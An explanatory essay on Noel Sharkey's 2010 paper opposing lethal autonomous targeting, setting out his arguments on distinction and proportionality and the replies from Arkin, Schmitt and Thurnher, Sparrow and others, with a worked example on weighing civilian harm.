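# Noel Sharkey's "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting" (2010)

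## The paper and the journal issue in which it appeared

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield in England, argued against giving machines that power in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010). The paper appeared in the *Journal of Military Ethics* (volume 9, number 4, pages 369–383). The best-known armed robots of the time, the Predator and Reaper drones over Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, still had human pilots who fired the missiles, but Sharkey was writing about what might replace those pilots. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013) identified the "Arkin-Sharkey debate", between Sharkey and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, as one of three threads that illustrate the whole dispute over new weapons.

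Sharkey writes that most of the US armed forces' roadmaps since 2004 have featured robots that kill automatically, with the human role shrinking in stages. He grants that this may bring considerable military advantages, but argues that it also risks breaches of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict (chiefly the Geneva Conventions and their protocols). That law restricts both whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians they may accept. The use of drones with human pilots already suggests how such weapons could be misused, by extending the range of legally questionable targeted killings (planned killings of chosen individuals who are not in custody). Sharkey also expects autonomy to worsen the alleged moral disengagement of drone pilots, a weakening of their sense of responsibility for the harm they cause. He wants international leaders to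 address the legal and moral questions now, before the weapons under development are finished.

A year later, in *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous*, Sharkey (2011) made much the same case on a single page and spelled out the question of blame. He argued that nobody can hold a robot to account for a wrongful killing, and that the people behind the robot form a long chain, from the programmer to the generals. By his own count, 51 countries had bought military robots or had programmes to develop them.

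Sharkey was 61 when the paper came out. He had trained in psychology as well as computing, and the British public knew him as the head judge of the television series *Robot Wars*. Since about 2006 he had been writing and speaking about military robots, and in 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that seeks a treaty against autonomous weapons.

### The plan he opposed

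Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by its relation to a loop, the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. When a human is in the loop, a person decides on each attack. When a human is on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, no one takes part after the machine is activated. Sharkey charged that US planners meant to move humans from in the loop to on the loop, and then to make the machines fully autonomous.

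The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) shows what Sharkey had in mind. Much of it deals with budgets, training and bandwidth, and a good deal of the automation it describes has nothing to do with killing, such as aircraft that taxi, land and refuel by themselves. In the near term, one operator would handle several aircraft, which the planners expected to cut the crews needed for transit flights by up to 40 percent. Later generations of a medium-sized successor to the Predator and Reaper would fly in swarms under a single pilot, on both lethal and non-lethal missions. The planners laid out a "path toward full autonomy" for fiscal years 2025 to 2047.

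Their reason was speed. They expected technology to cut the time for the whole cycle to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. No person can take part in each step at that pace, so humans would increasingly be "on the loop", watching over certain decisions while the machine made them.

Sharkey quoted this passage in 2011, including the forecast that machines would make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input. He left out the next paragraph, where the planners make any authority to kill contingent on political and military leaders first resolving the legal and ethical questions. These include whether machines should have this ability at all, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who is responsible for mistakes. The planners want the discussion to happen in the near term, so that the technology does not outpace it. That is close to what Sharkey was asking for, but he thought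 machines should not have this ability, while the Air Force planned for full autonomy with the questions still open.

The planners also promised that commanders would set the degree of autonomy for each type of mission, and that the humans monitoring it could override the system instantly. Sharkey doubted the override. He described a person on the loop as someone who sends in the swarm and can "possibly call it off again if radio or satellite contact is available". His doubt seems right, since an enemy can remove the supervisor by jamming the link. But even while the link holds, a supervisor can do little about decisions made in nanoseconds.

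In February 2014 the U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) superseded the Flight Plan. By then the Pentagon had a general policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive was in force in May 2025, when Horowitz (2025) explained its requirements in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz is well informed but hardly neutral, since the Pentagon office he worked in wrote the update.

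The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, but it does not require a human in the loop or prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons two extra times, once before formal development and once before fielding. Non-lethal systems and systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from these reviews. The directive does not cover research, prototypes or experiments. For nuclear weapons, however, the United States promised in a 2022 policy statement to keep a human in the loop.

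Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary, because it suggests a constant human oversight that even ordinary weapons lack. His best example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it, but when too many missiles come in at once, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a person could. Horowitz sees human judgement throughout, because a commander has authorised the system and an operator has switched it to automatic. He reasons the same way about a future missile that can't be recalled after launch and uses a computer-vision algorithm to look for its own target.

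Autonomy in weapons is indeed older and more ordinary than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. But the missile example also shows how broadly the term "human judgement" can be applied. A person decides that force may be used, and software then decides what to hit, which is the step Sharkey opposes in his title. Horowitz himself finds it much easier to imagine software that reliably identifies enemy ships and aircraft than software that judges whether an individual is a combatant.

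### Two rules for attacks

Sharkey names two rules of international humanitarian law that autonomous weapons might break.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. A soldier may shoot at an enemy rifleman crossing a field, but not at the farmer working in it. If the rifleman then falls wounded, or drops his weapon and raises his hands, he becomes *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds, sickness, surrender or capture), and the soldier may no longer shoot at him, even though he still wears the same uniform. To obey the rule, a fighter needs discrimination, the ability to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects.

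Once a target is lawful, the principle of proportionality requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A single sniper firing from the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but a commander who flattens the building with thirty families inside has almost certainly broken the rule. Bombing a large ammunition depot with one civilian truck driver at the gate might well be lawful. The law allows some civilian deaths but sets no number at which they become excessive. Someone has to weigh them against the military advantage before the attack, based on what he or she knows at the time.

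### The special issue and the conference

Sharkey's paper is interesting partly because of the issue it appeared in, which the journal devoted to emerging military technologies. George Lucas, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, introduced the issue in *Postmodern War* (2010). He warned that robots, cyberweapons and enhanced soldiers might make war the easiest course in a political conflict. He also hoped they might make war less indiscriminate and help to turn conventional war between states into something closer to law enforcement by peacekeeping coalitions.

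The issue came out of a year of work at the Naval Academy. According to Congressional Digest's *Ethical Ramifications of New Military Technologies* (2013), the Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership devoted its research programme for fiscal year 2010 to this subject because ethical thinking seldom keeps pace with the deployment of advanced technology. The year ended with the McCain Conference, held in Annapolis on 22 and 23 April 2010, which covered unmanned systems, soldier enhancement, non-lethal weapons and cyberwarfare. ASU News's *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010) lists four research partners: Arizona State, Case Western Reserve, California Polytechnic and the Naval Postgraduate School.

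The journal issue ends with the conference's summary, Barrett's *Executive Summary and Command Brief* (2010, pp. 424–431). The Stockdale Center prepared it for the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps, the heads of two of the services whose plans were under discussion. Edward Barrett, the Center's director of research, had already testified on the subject before the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 March 2010, with Peter W. Singer, who also wrote for the issue. Sharkey's paper therefore appeared alongside advice for serving commanders, in a journal that military ethicists read.

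In *The Ethics Of Killer Apps*, Singer, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, asked why people find the ethics of new weapons so hard to discuss and gave seven reasons, including money and the divide between engineers and ethicists. He also criticized the "ethical governor", software meant to keep a weapon within the laws of war, as so far "all design concept, but no reality". The philosopher Patrick Lin wrote about what he called blowback, the unintended effects of military technology on society. In *Military 2.0*, an advance version of his paper, he worries that robots could make war more likely, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers suffers less politically for starting one.

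The ethical governor was Arkin's project. His paper, "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems", begins on page 332. He argues that robots could one day behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do, though he admits that it is too early to tell whether the research will succeed. The next paper is "Moral Predators: The Duty to Employ Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles", by the philosopher Bradley Strawser. Strawser had presented the idea in January at a meeting of the International Society for Military Ethics, in a session that Barrett chaired. The programme, ISME (2010), lists his talk as "UAVs as Ethically Obligatory" (a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone).

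Sharkey's paper starts on page 369, directly after Strawser's, so anyone reading the issue in order had just finished two arguments in favour of military robots, Arkin's and Strawser's. Strawser defends aircraft that a person flies remotely, and he disagrees with Sharkey about what drones have done and what can be learned from them. Arkin defends autonomous machines, so he and Sharkey disagree about the central question, though both are roboticists who know how little the machines of 2010 could do.

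The three papers appeared together again in Routledge's *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, a 2014 collection of articles from the journal. Lucas and Strawser edited it with Timothy Demy of the US Naval War College. Lucas did not share Sharkey's politics, and a year earlier had called proposals to outlaw autonomous weapons "premature, ill timed, and ill informed". But the editors added a second critique of Arkin, Ryan Tonkens's "The Case Against Robotic Warfare: A Response to Arkin", and placed it immediately after Arkin's chapter.

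## Discrimination: can a machine tell whom it may attack?

In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*, Sharkey bases his warning about the principle of distinction on an argument he also made in several other texts of those years, including *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). The law requires attackers to spare civilians and fighters who are hors de combat. He argues that this takes adequate senses, a usable definition of "civilian", and enough common sense to work out what people intend, and that robots lack all three, so humans must not hand them the decision to attack.

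The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A robot that can't discriminate might still do less harm than a frightened soldier who can, and it couldn't harm civilians in a place where there are none. The main replies to Sharkey's position each start from one of these possibilities.

### What robots lack

Sharkey says that cameras, infrared sensors, sonar and lasers can establish that something is a human, but not much else. In 2012 some laboratory systems could recognise still faces. He doubted that they could recognise moving people in the fog of war, and pointed out that British teenagers evade surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

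Even with better sensors, a machine would still lack a definition of a civilian. A computer carries out procedures that someone has written down in full, which Sharkey compares to following a knitting pattern. A programmer could write "if civilian, do not shoot", but would then have to spell out what a civilian is, and the law doesn't help. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and Protocol I of 1977 in effect defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. The protocol also says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Sharkey quotes this rule in *Killing Made Easy*, a book chapter, but doesn't discuss its implications. A programmer could apply the rule by making the machine hold its fire whenever it was unsure, but that would help only if the machine could tell a doubtful case from a clear one.

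Common sense matters most against insurgents, who don't wear uniforms. A soldier has to judge them by what they seem to be doing and what they are likely to do next. Sharkey concedes that if all enemy combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, robots might raise much the same problems as ordinary bombing. But in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) he assumed that "the whole point" of robot weapons was to fight insurgents. That was a natural assumption during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it fits less well with wars between advanced states. Planners also want robot weapons for those wars, where jamming and speed make remote control difficult.

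In 2009 Sharkey expected that for the next 25 years a robot weapon would at best resemble the BLU-108, an American submunition that releases four small warheads over a target area. Their sensors pick out hot objects of a certain height, so over a town they would destroy buses and cars. The BLU-108 at least covers only 820 feet all around, while a mobile robot can travel until its fuel runs out. By 2012 Sharkey accepted that machines might achieve limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond computation, though he could not rule out a surprise.

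### Sharkey's examples

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. It checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if the signal isn't friendly. Sharkey grants that this is a weak form of discrimination, but the Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. If the enemy army put the radar on the school, the radar is a military object, and the danger to the children below is a matter of proportionality rather than discrimination. But nobody can weigh that danger without knowing about the school, and the Harpy cannot detect it.

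J. S. Canning, a naval engineer, proposed that machines should target only other machines and leave men to target men. Sharkey objected that a robot can rarely hit a weapon without hitting the person holding it, and may not be able to tell weapons from other things. In his example, a robot kills a little girl because it mistakes the ice cream she is offering it for a weapon, an error that better object recognition would prevent.

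Even a flawless rifle detector would not save children who had been forced to carry empty rifles. It would pick them out because they carry rifles, and the image might not show that the rifles are empty or that the children are there against their will. A soldier standing close by might guess this from their faces or from the adults behind them, but a soldier at a distance might well get it wrong too.

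Sharkey's last example is insurgents burying their dead. He calls lethal force "inappropriate" here, a broader term than "unlawful". The men at the graveside are not wounded and have not surrendered, so they are probably still lawful targets if they belong to an enemy armed force. But if they are civilians who sometimes fight, soldiers may attack them only while they take part in the hostilities, as the military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) note in *Out of the Loop*. Burying the dead is not taking part. Whether an attack on the funeral is lawful could therefore depend on facts that a camera doesn't record.

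### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin's 2010 paper argues a rival case without mentioning Sharkey. He accepts much of Sharkey's diagnosis, and his list of "daunting problems remaining" includes creating software that can tell combatants from noncombatants. But he thinks robots should be compared with human soldiers, who often break the rules, so a robot that breaks them less could be worth having even if it is imperfect.

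He gives six reasons why it might. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, whereas a soldier who waits may die. It could carry better sensors than human eyes, including radar that penetrates walls. Engineers can build it to have no fear or anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. In a mixed unit, it could also watch everyone's conduct and report violations, which might by itself make the soldiers behave better.

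Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes largely from a November 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's Office, based on a survey of soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 percent of the troops would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Although the troops had received ethics training, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to. Troops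 with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

The survey findings that Arkin lists are grim, but they show how often troops resent or ignore the rules, not how often they mistake civilians for fighters. A marine who kicks a farmer knows that he is kicking a farmer. Sharkey's question is whether a machine can tell civilians from fighters, and a robot without anger would be an improvement only if it could already do that. In *LAWS and the Law*, a reply to Arkin, Kevin Schieman (2024) of the US Military Academy at West Point argues that soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what the law requires of them, while machines so far have generally lacked that understanding.

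Arkin has better evidence in cases where people misidentified a target. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher add a case from 1994, when American F-15 pilots flew close enough to see two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. A machine might well have done better both times. But instruments can determine an aircraft's height, speed and type, so these cases are weak evidence of how well a machine would identify people on foot.

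The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), rejects Arkin's standard that a robot need only do better than human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow thinks the standard for protecting innocent people is arguably perfection, even though humans seldom reach it. He thinks the comparison with soldiers makes sense only if the number of deaths is all that matters. Villagers in the line of fire might still prefer a machine that kills two civilians to soldiers who kill three. Sparrow replies that this preference hardly counts as consent, because the attacking army has forced the choice on them. He is right about consent, but the villagers would still have a good reason to choose the machine.

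### The ethical governor

Programmers would build Arkin's ethical governor by translating the laws of war and the rules of engagement into constraints that forbid or require certain actions. When the robot's other software proposed an attack, the governor would check it against these constraints and block any attack that violated them. Sharkey calls the result "a bunch of complex conditionals", meaning if-then statements. In an example he takes from *The Economist*, a Predator is about to destroy a car full of terrorists when the car starts to overtake a bus full of schoolchildren, so the aircraft waits until the car is past the bus.

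The rule is sensible, but the governor cannot determine whether the bus is full of children or guards. In his 2012 article, Sharkey described it as a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet developed. It had no sensors, and it could not tell a baby from a wounded soldier or work out how a law applies in a particular situation. Arkin's own list of unsolved problems largely supports this criticism, as it includes both telling combatants from noncombatants and translating the laws of war into a form that machines can use.

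Arkin also proposed that a human operator could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in, and others have suggested that the robot could ask for instructions in hard cases. Sparrow objects that this would sacrifice speed and independence from radio links, which are two of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. He adds that recognising a hard case takes as much ethical judgement as resolving it. That seems too strong, because a junior doctor can know that a case is beyond her without being able to diagnose it. But the robot's confidence would have to be a good guide to whether it was right, which is also necessary for following Protocol I's rule about people whose civilian status is in doubt.

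Sharkey also objects to Arkin's claim that robots could be more "humane" than humans. Being humane means showing kindness, mercy or compassion, and he thinks it makes no sense to attribute these to a machine. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott, who criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested renaming such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Sharkey gives the example of a care home whose owner saves money on heating until the residents suffer hypothermia. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature, which makes the residents better off, though nobody would call the thermostat ethical.

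The warning is useful, because a general who hears that a robot is "ethical" may send it where he would not send a machine with a list of forbidden targets. But it doesn't refute Arkin's main claim, which he can make without the word "humane", that fewer civilians would die if armies used robots with his software. Sharkey comes close to accepting the project on those terms in *Killing Made Easy*, where he writes that the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints that help to cut civilian casualties.

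### Places without civilians

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, mainly answer *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. They also quote a 2011 article in which Sharkey is pessimistic about sensors. They accept that the principle of distinction applies to autonomous weapons, but separate weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully.

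Schmitt and Thurnher argue that armies could lawfully use even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants, provided they used it away from civilians, for example against a tank formation in a remote desert or from warships on the high seas far from shipping lanes. Their example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, so firing it at cities was unlawful. Firing it at troops in the open desert could be lawful, because there was nobody else to hit. Users of an autonomous weapon that cannot discriminate would have to confine it to such an area, and arguably to a limited time, since few places stay empty of civilians for ever. A weapon designed for use against people in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could discriminate.

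This is a good answer to anyone who says that autonomous weapons are necessarily indiscriminate. Sharkey anticipated it in 2009, when he wrote that if armies could restrict robots to a "kill box", a defined area for attacks, the law could treat their use like a bombing mission. He saw this as a reason to write new laws constraining the weapons, while Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law already does enough.

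Sparrow, who cites two of Sharkey's 2012 articles, favours a ban but reaches a similar view about restricted settings. Anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets. In air combat, or in attacks on artillery and air defences, military systems are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. The claim that machines will never reliably tell military from non-military targets in such settings "simply looks false", Sparrow writes.

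Sharkey finds it harder to see how a machine could recognise an enemy who is hors de combat (out of the fight). A warship may still look operational on radar when it is so badly holed that the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. A gravely wounded soldier may look like one lying in ambush. Clearing civilians from the area solves neither problem. Some writers have suggested that troops carry "surrender beacons", but an unconscious soldier could not switch one on.

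Sparrow wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war people owe their enemies respect as fellow human beings, and that having a robot kill them, however accurately, treats them like vermin. He admits that this depends partly on current conventions about what is disrespectful.

### Recognising an object and judging a person

Sharkey's point about definitions is outdated in the form he gave it. He assumed that a programmer would have to write down what a civilian is. Engineers now train image classifiers on large numbers of labelled examples, and the software learns to sort new images without a written definition. Current AI models can easily tell an ice cream from a pistol in an ordinary photograph, so the case against autonomous weapons can no longer rest on that example. The models can also describe what the people in the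 picture seem to be doing, which weakens the claim that machines have no common sense. A blurred figure in a drone's infrared camera is harder to identify, and an enemy will try to deceive the software, as the teenagers did with their hoods.

Legal status is harder to learn from examples, because somebody has to label the examples correctly. A tank is easy to label, but if a man is standing in a doorway with a rifle, somebody would have to find out whether he was a fighter, a guard or a farmer afraid of thieves, and the image might be the same in each case. Sparrow points out that in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Schmitt and Thurnher would reply that a machine need not rely on one image, since it could watch a person for a long time and intercept communications. That would help, but the software would still have to infer the man's status from his behaviour.

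Schieman gives an example where even a perfect description of the scene would not be enough to tell whether an attack is allowed. In counter-insurgency wars, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A machine could correctly identify two men lifting a third into a car, but whether anyone may fire at the car depends on the law, the orders in force and the reasons behind both.

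Schieman considers whether a machine could learn to comply with the law from examples of lawful attacks, without being given explicit rules. He has some sympathy for the idea, but thinks the machine would learn only an approximation of the ban on targeting civilians, perhaps one with unintended exceptions. Because people cannot see how a trained network reaches its outputs, they could not be sure which rule it had learned. In early 2024, he also called such systems brittle when given cases unlike their training data. Newer models handle unfamiliar tasks much better, which weakens this objection more than the one about hidden exceptions.

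The same distinction matters for AI-guided drones. If a pilot picks out a tank and the software then steers the drone onto it, the drone works like the "fire and forget" missiles that Schmitt and Thurnher class as semi-autonomous. The software has to keep recognising the tank, but the pilot has already judged that it is a lawful target. A high hit rate for such drones therefore cannot show that software could choose the targets. Sharkey's 25-year forecast, which runs until 2034, already looks too pessimistic about recognising objects, but it may still prove right about telling the innocent from combatants.

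Military planners need not wait for machines that can discriminate if they can keep the weapons to places where they seldom have to. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, calls lethal autonomous weapons "a technological reality" and expects them to spread on the battlefield within a few years. He proposes limiting the types of targets and the situations in which units may use the weapons, and training the people who plan the attacks. But he would leave most restrictions to the planning of each operation, because sweeping ones would make the weapons less useful. The officers who plan the mission would then largely decide whether a weapon that cannot discriminate stays in the empty desert.

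## Proportionality: can the value of an attack be computed?

Suppose a machine could correctly identify everyone in a street, and the street held an enemy commander and nine shoppers. The machine may aim at the commander, but somebody still has to decide whether nine civilian deaths would be too many. The principle of proportionality governs that decision. Sharkey doubts that a machine could apply it, because he thinks it calls for a judgement that nobody knows how to turn into a calculation. He set out his reasons in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, a year before *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting*, and repeated them almost word for word in *Killing Made Easy*.

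### The legal test

Article 51(5)(b) of Protocol I gives the standard wording of the proportionality rule. It prohibits any attack that "may be expected" to kill or injure civilians or to damage their property, if the total harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States never joined the protocol, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in the Red Cross study *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), find that state practice has made the rule part of customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

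Schmitt and Thurnher explain that, because of the words "expected" and "anticipated" in the rule, an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken it, provided that five was acceptable for the advantage he anticipated. The requirement that the advantage be "concrete and direct" excludes vague hopes. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (AWS are autonomous weapon systems), cites a Red Cross commentary that limits military advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces.

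"Excessive" is harder to define. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a greater advantage justifies more harm, but they give no other guidance on quantity. They reject comparing the number of dead civilians with the number of dead combatants as the test. A programmer would still not know how much harm is excessive for a given advantage. Sharkey makes the same complaint when he writes that the phrase "is not a specification".

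A programmer would also have to decide what the machine should do in doubtful cases. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive, so a doubtful attack goes unpunished. Adil Haque, whom Zając quotes, thinks soldiers should hold back unless an attack is clearly proportionate. A machine that followed the statute would allow every doubtful attack that a machine following Haque's standard would rule out.

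### What the commander has to weigh

Sharkey's main premise is that civilian lives and military advantage have no common measure. He asks what value anyone could assign to killing an insurgent relative to the lives of the children nearby. Military people call this one of the hardest decisions a commander makes. Sharkey doesn't doubt that, but a programmer would still not know what to measure.

The advantage is hard to estimate even by itself, because it is the difference between what happens if the commander attacks and what happens if he doesn't, and only one of these can be observed. Killing a famous enemy leader may please voters at home without weakening the enemy much, and a strike that enrages the local population may leave the attacker worse off. Sharkey grants that the calculation can be made in extreme cases, such as when an enemy force carries weapons that could kill everyone in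 a large city.

The target may not be there at all. Sharkey cites the journalist Seymour Hersh's report that CIA drone operators in Afghanistan mistook a man for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, later reported to be local men looking for scrap metal. Informants also lie. In Operation Phoenix, an American assassination programme during the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on the list to get rid of gambling debts or settle family quarrels. Sharkey concludes that the value of a target must be weighted by the probability that it is present, and calls this an "impossible calculation" unless someone sees the target when the attack begins. This is too strong, because analysts can give rough odds that a man is at home, and a machine can multiply the target's value by them. The lack of a common measure is a much more serious obstacle.

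Sharkey therefore concludes that the decision is qualitative and subjective, and that it should be left to experienced commanders who understand the situation and can answer for the result.

Sharkey's demand for a specification is dated here, as it is for the definition of a civilian. A current AI model can read a description of a planned strike and give a reasoned opinion on whether the harm looks excessive. But that opinion can be checked only against other people's opinions, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. This makes it harder to verify than a label such as "tank", which someone can check by inspecting the object. Engineers could train a model to imitate one army's lawyers, but it would reproduce whatever weight those lawyers gave to civilian lives.

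### The easy problem and the hard problem

Arkin suggested in a 2009 book that robots could calculate proportionality better than people. In his 2012 article for the Red Cross's journal, Sharkey replied that this could be true only of the "easy proportionality problem", which is choosing the weapon and aim that will do the least harm to civilians. The US military already used software called bugsplat for this. The "hard proportionality problem" is deciding whether to attack at all.

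In Sharkey's example, a school with 200 children is near the target. Software might help the attackers choose a bomb that kills fifty of the children instead of all of them. Even if the software works well, somebody still has to decide whether the target is worth the lives of fifty children.

The law also separates these two problems. The ICRC (International Committee of the Red Cross) explains in the report of an expert meeting that incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions to reduce it and did not expect it to be excessive. Sharkey's easy problem falls under precautions, so a machine could solve it perfectly without judging proportionality.

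Even Schmitt and Thurnher agree with Sharkey about most of this. They describe the American procedure for estimating collateral damage, which takes account of the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely civilians are to be inside. They have no doubt that a machine could make this estimate. But the estimate only determines how senior the officer who approves the attack must be. That officer then has to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage.

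Zając calls the estimate "physics, not ethics", but this easy problem is easy only compared with the hard one. Physics can be used to predict the blast, but not how many people are sleeping in a building. Some deaths also come later. In one of Zając's examples, an attack on a bridge damages the power plant next to it, and people die of treatable illnesses because they can't charge their phones to call an ambulance. He thinks attackers must count these deaths, and proposes loading the locations of essential services into the machine's memory.

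### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An enemy officer is asleep in a certain house with probability 0.6. The planners value his death at 10 units of military advantage and expect a strike to kill four civilians. The expected advantage is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units. To compare this with four deaths, the machine needs a weight *w* for each civilian life, in the same units. It may attack if 4 × *w* is at most 6.

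If *w* is 1, the harm comes to 4 units and the strike goes ahead. If *w* is 2, the harm comes to 8 and the machine does not fire. The answer changes at *w* = 1.5. Better intelligence would raise this threshold but not remove it. If the planners were certain that the officer was at home, the answer would change at *w* = 2.5, and anyone who set the weight at 3 would still forbid the strike.

The arithmetic is simple, but the law doesn't specify *w* or the 10 units, so the planners had to make up both. Only the ratio of the two matters. With a weight of 1, the officer's certain death is worth up to ten civilian lives, and with a weight of 2, up to five. Whoever programs the machine has to choose how many civilian lives that death is worth, whether or not they think of it in those terms. The formula also treats harm as excessive as soon as it outweighs the advantage, whereas some lawyers would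 say that "excessive" allows a margin, whose size the law doesn't specify either.

Philosophers have proposed numbers for some cases. Thomas Hurka, whom Zając discusses, thinks that a nation must weigh its own soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. Zając applies this to an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. The captain knew a mother and child were in a building, tried other ways to get the occupants out, and then fired missiles at it. Hurka's rate allows this if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but it would not if two mothers and four children had been inside. So some cases of the hard problem can be reasoned about, and Sharkey's claim that there is no measure needs some qualification. But few attacks save a known number of soldiers, and Hurka's rate can't be used to value a tank or a bridge in lives.

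### Limits set in advance

Human commanders have no formula either. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the law requires them only to be reasonable, and think it wrong to require more of a machine. They also suggest that, before launch, a commander could set the maximum civilian harm the weapon may cause for each kind of target. In an intense war, they think a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable.

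Schmitt and Thurnher know that the right limit on civilian harm depends on the circumstances. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far behind the front. Destroying a command post might justify five civilian deaths early in a war, but not when the enemy is close to defeat. The limits would therefore have to be very low, or people would have to adjust them before launch or by radio during the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that software will eventually adjust them itself, for example by accepting more harm when it finds many tanks together. But they doubt that machines will soon be able to robustly assess military advantage, so for now people would make the decision when they program and launch the weapon.

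Zając develops the idea into "price tags" for military hardware in conventional wars of attrition. He argues that this would sacrifice less than it seems to, because soldiers in a battle seldom know how destroying one tank will affect the campaign. They destroy it because it might kill them, or because the side that loses more tanks will probably lose the war. For strikes on chosen targets, he would let commanders judge proportionality hours or even days ahead.

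This is a strong reply to Sharkey, because people would still make the hard decision and the machine would only apply it. He had already conceded that commanders use a "subjective metric" and make mistakes. He answers that commanders can be held to account, and that a machine can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) restates his two problems and adds in a note that human failures in these judgements do not justify automating more of them.

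That is fair, but human failures don't justify trusting commanders either. Sharkey doesn't explain how experience helps a person weigh things that have no common measure. He quotes an Air Force colonel who speaks of "gut instinct or sixth sense", which may well describe how the decision feels but isn't evidence that it is right. Engineers could test a machine with any method that distinguishes a commander's good judgements from his bad ones. Without such a method, it is hard to know what his experience contributes.

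Schmitt and Thurnher don't explain why a tank should be worth one civilian rather than none or three. They also don't discuss totals. A swarm that destroyed a hundred tanks could kill a hundred civilians without exceeding the limit for any one tank, and the commander who set the limit might have refused to accept that total. Since Protocol I requires an attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, somebody has to keep checking whether the limit still makes sense.

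### The limits in Gaza

The war in Gaza has produced the best-documented case of preset limits used with AI-assisted targeting. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. According to two sources in the text archived by the AI Incident Database, the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it was permissible to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative Lavender marked.

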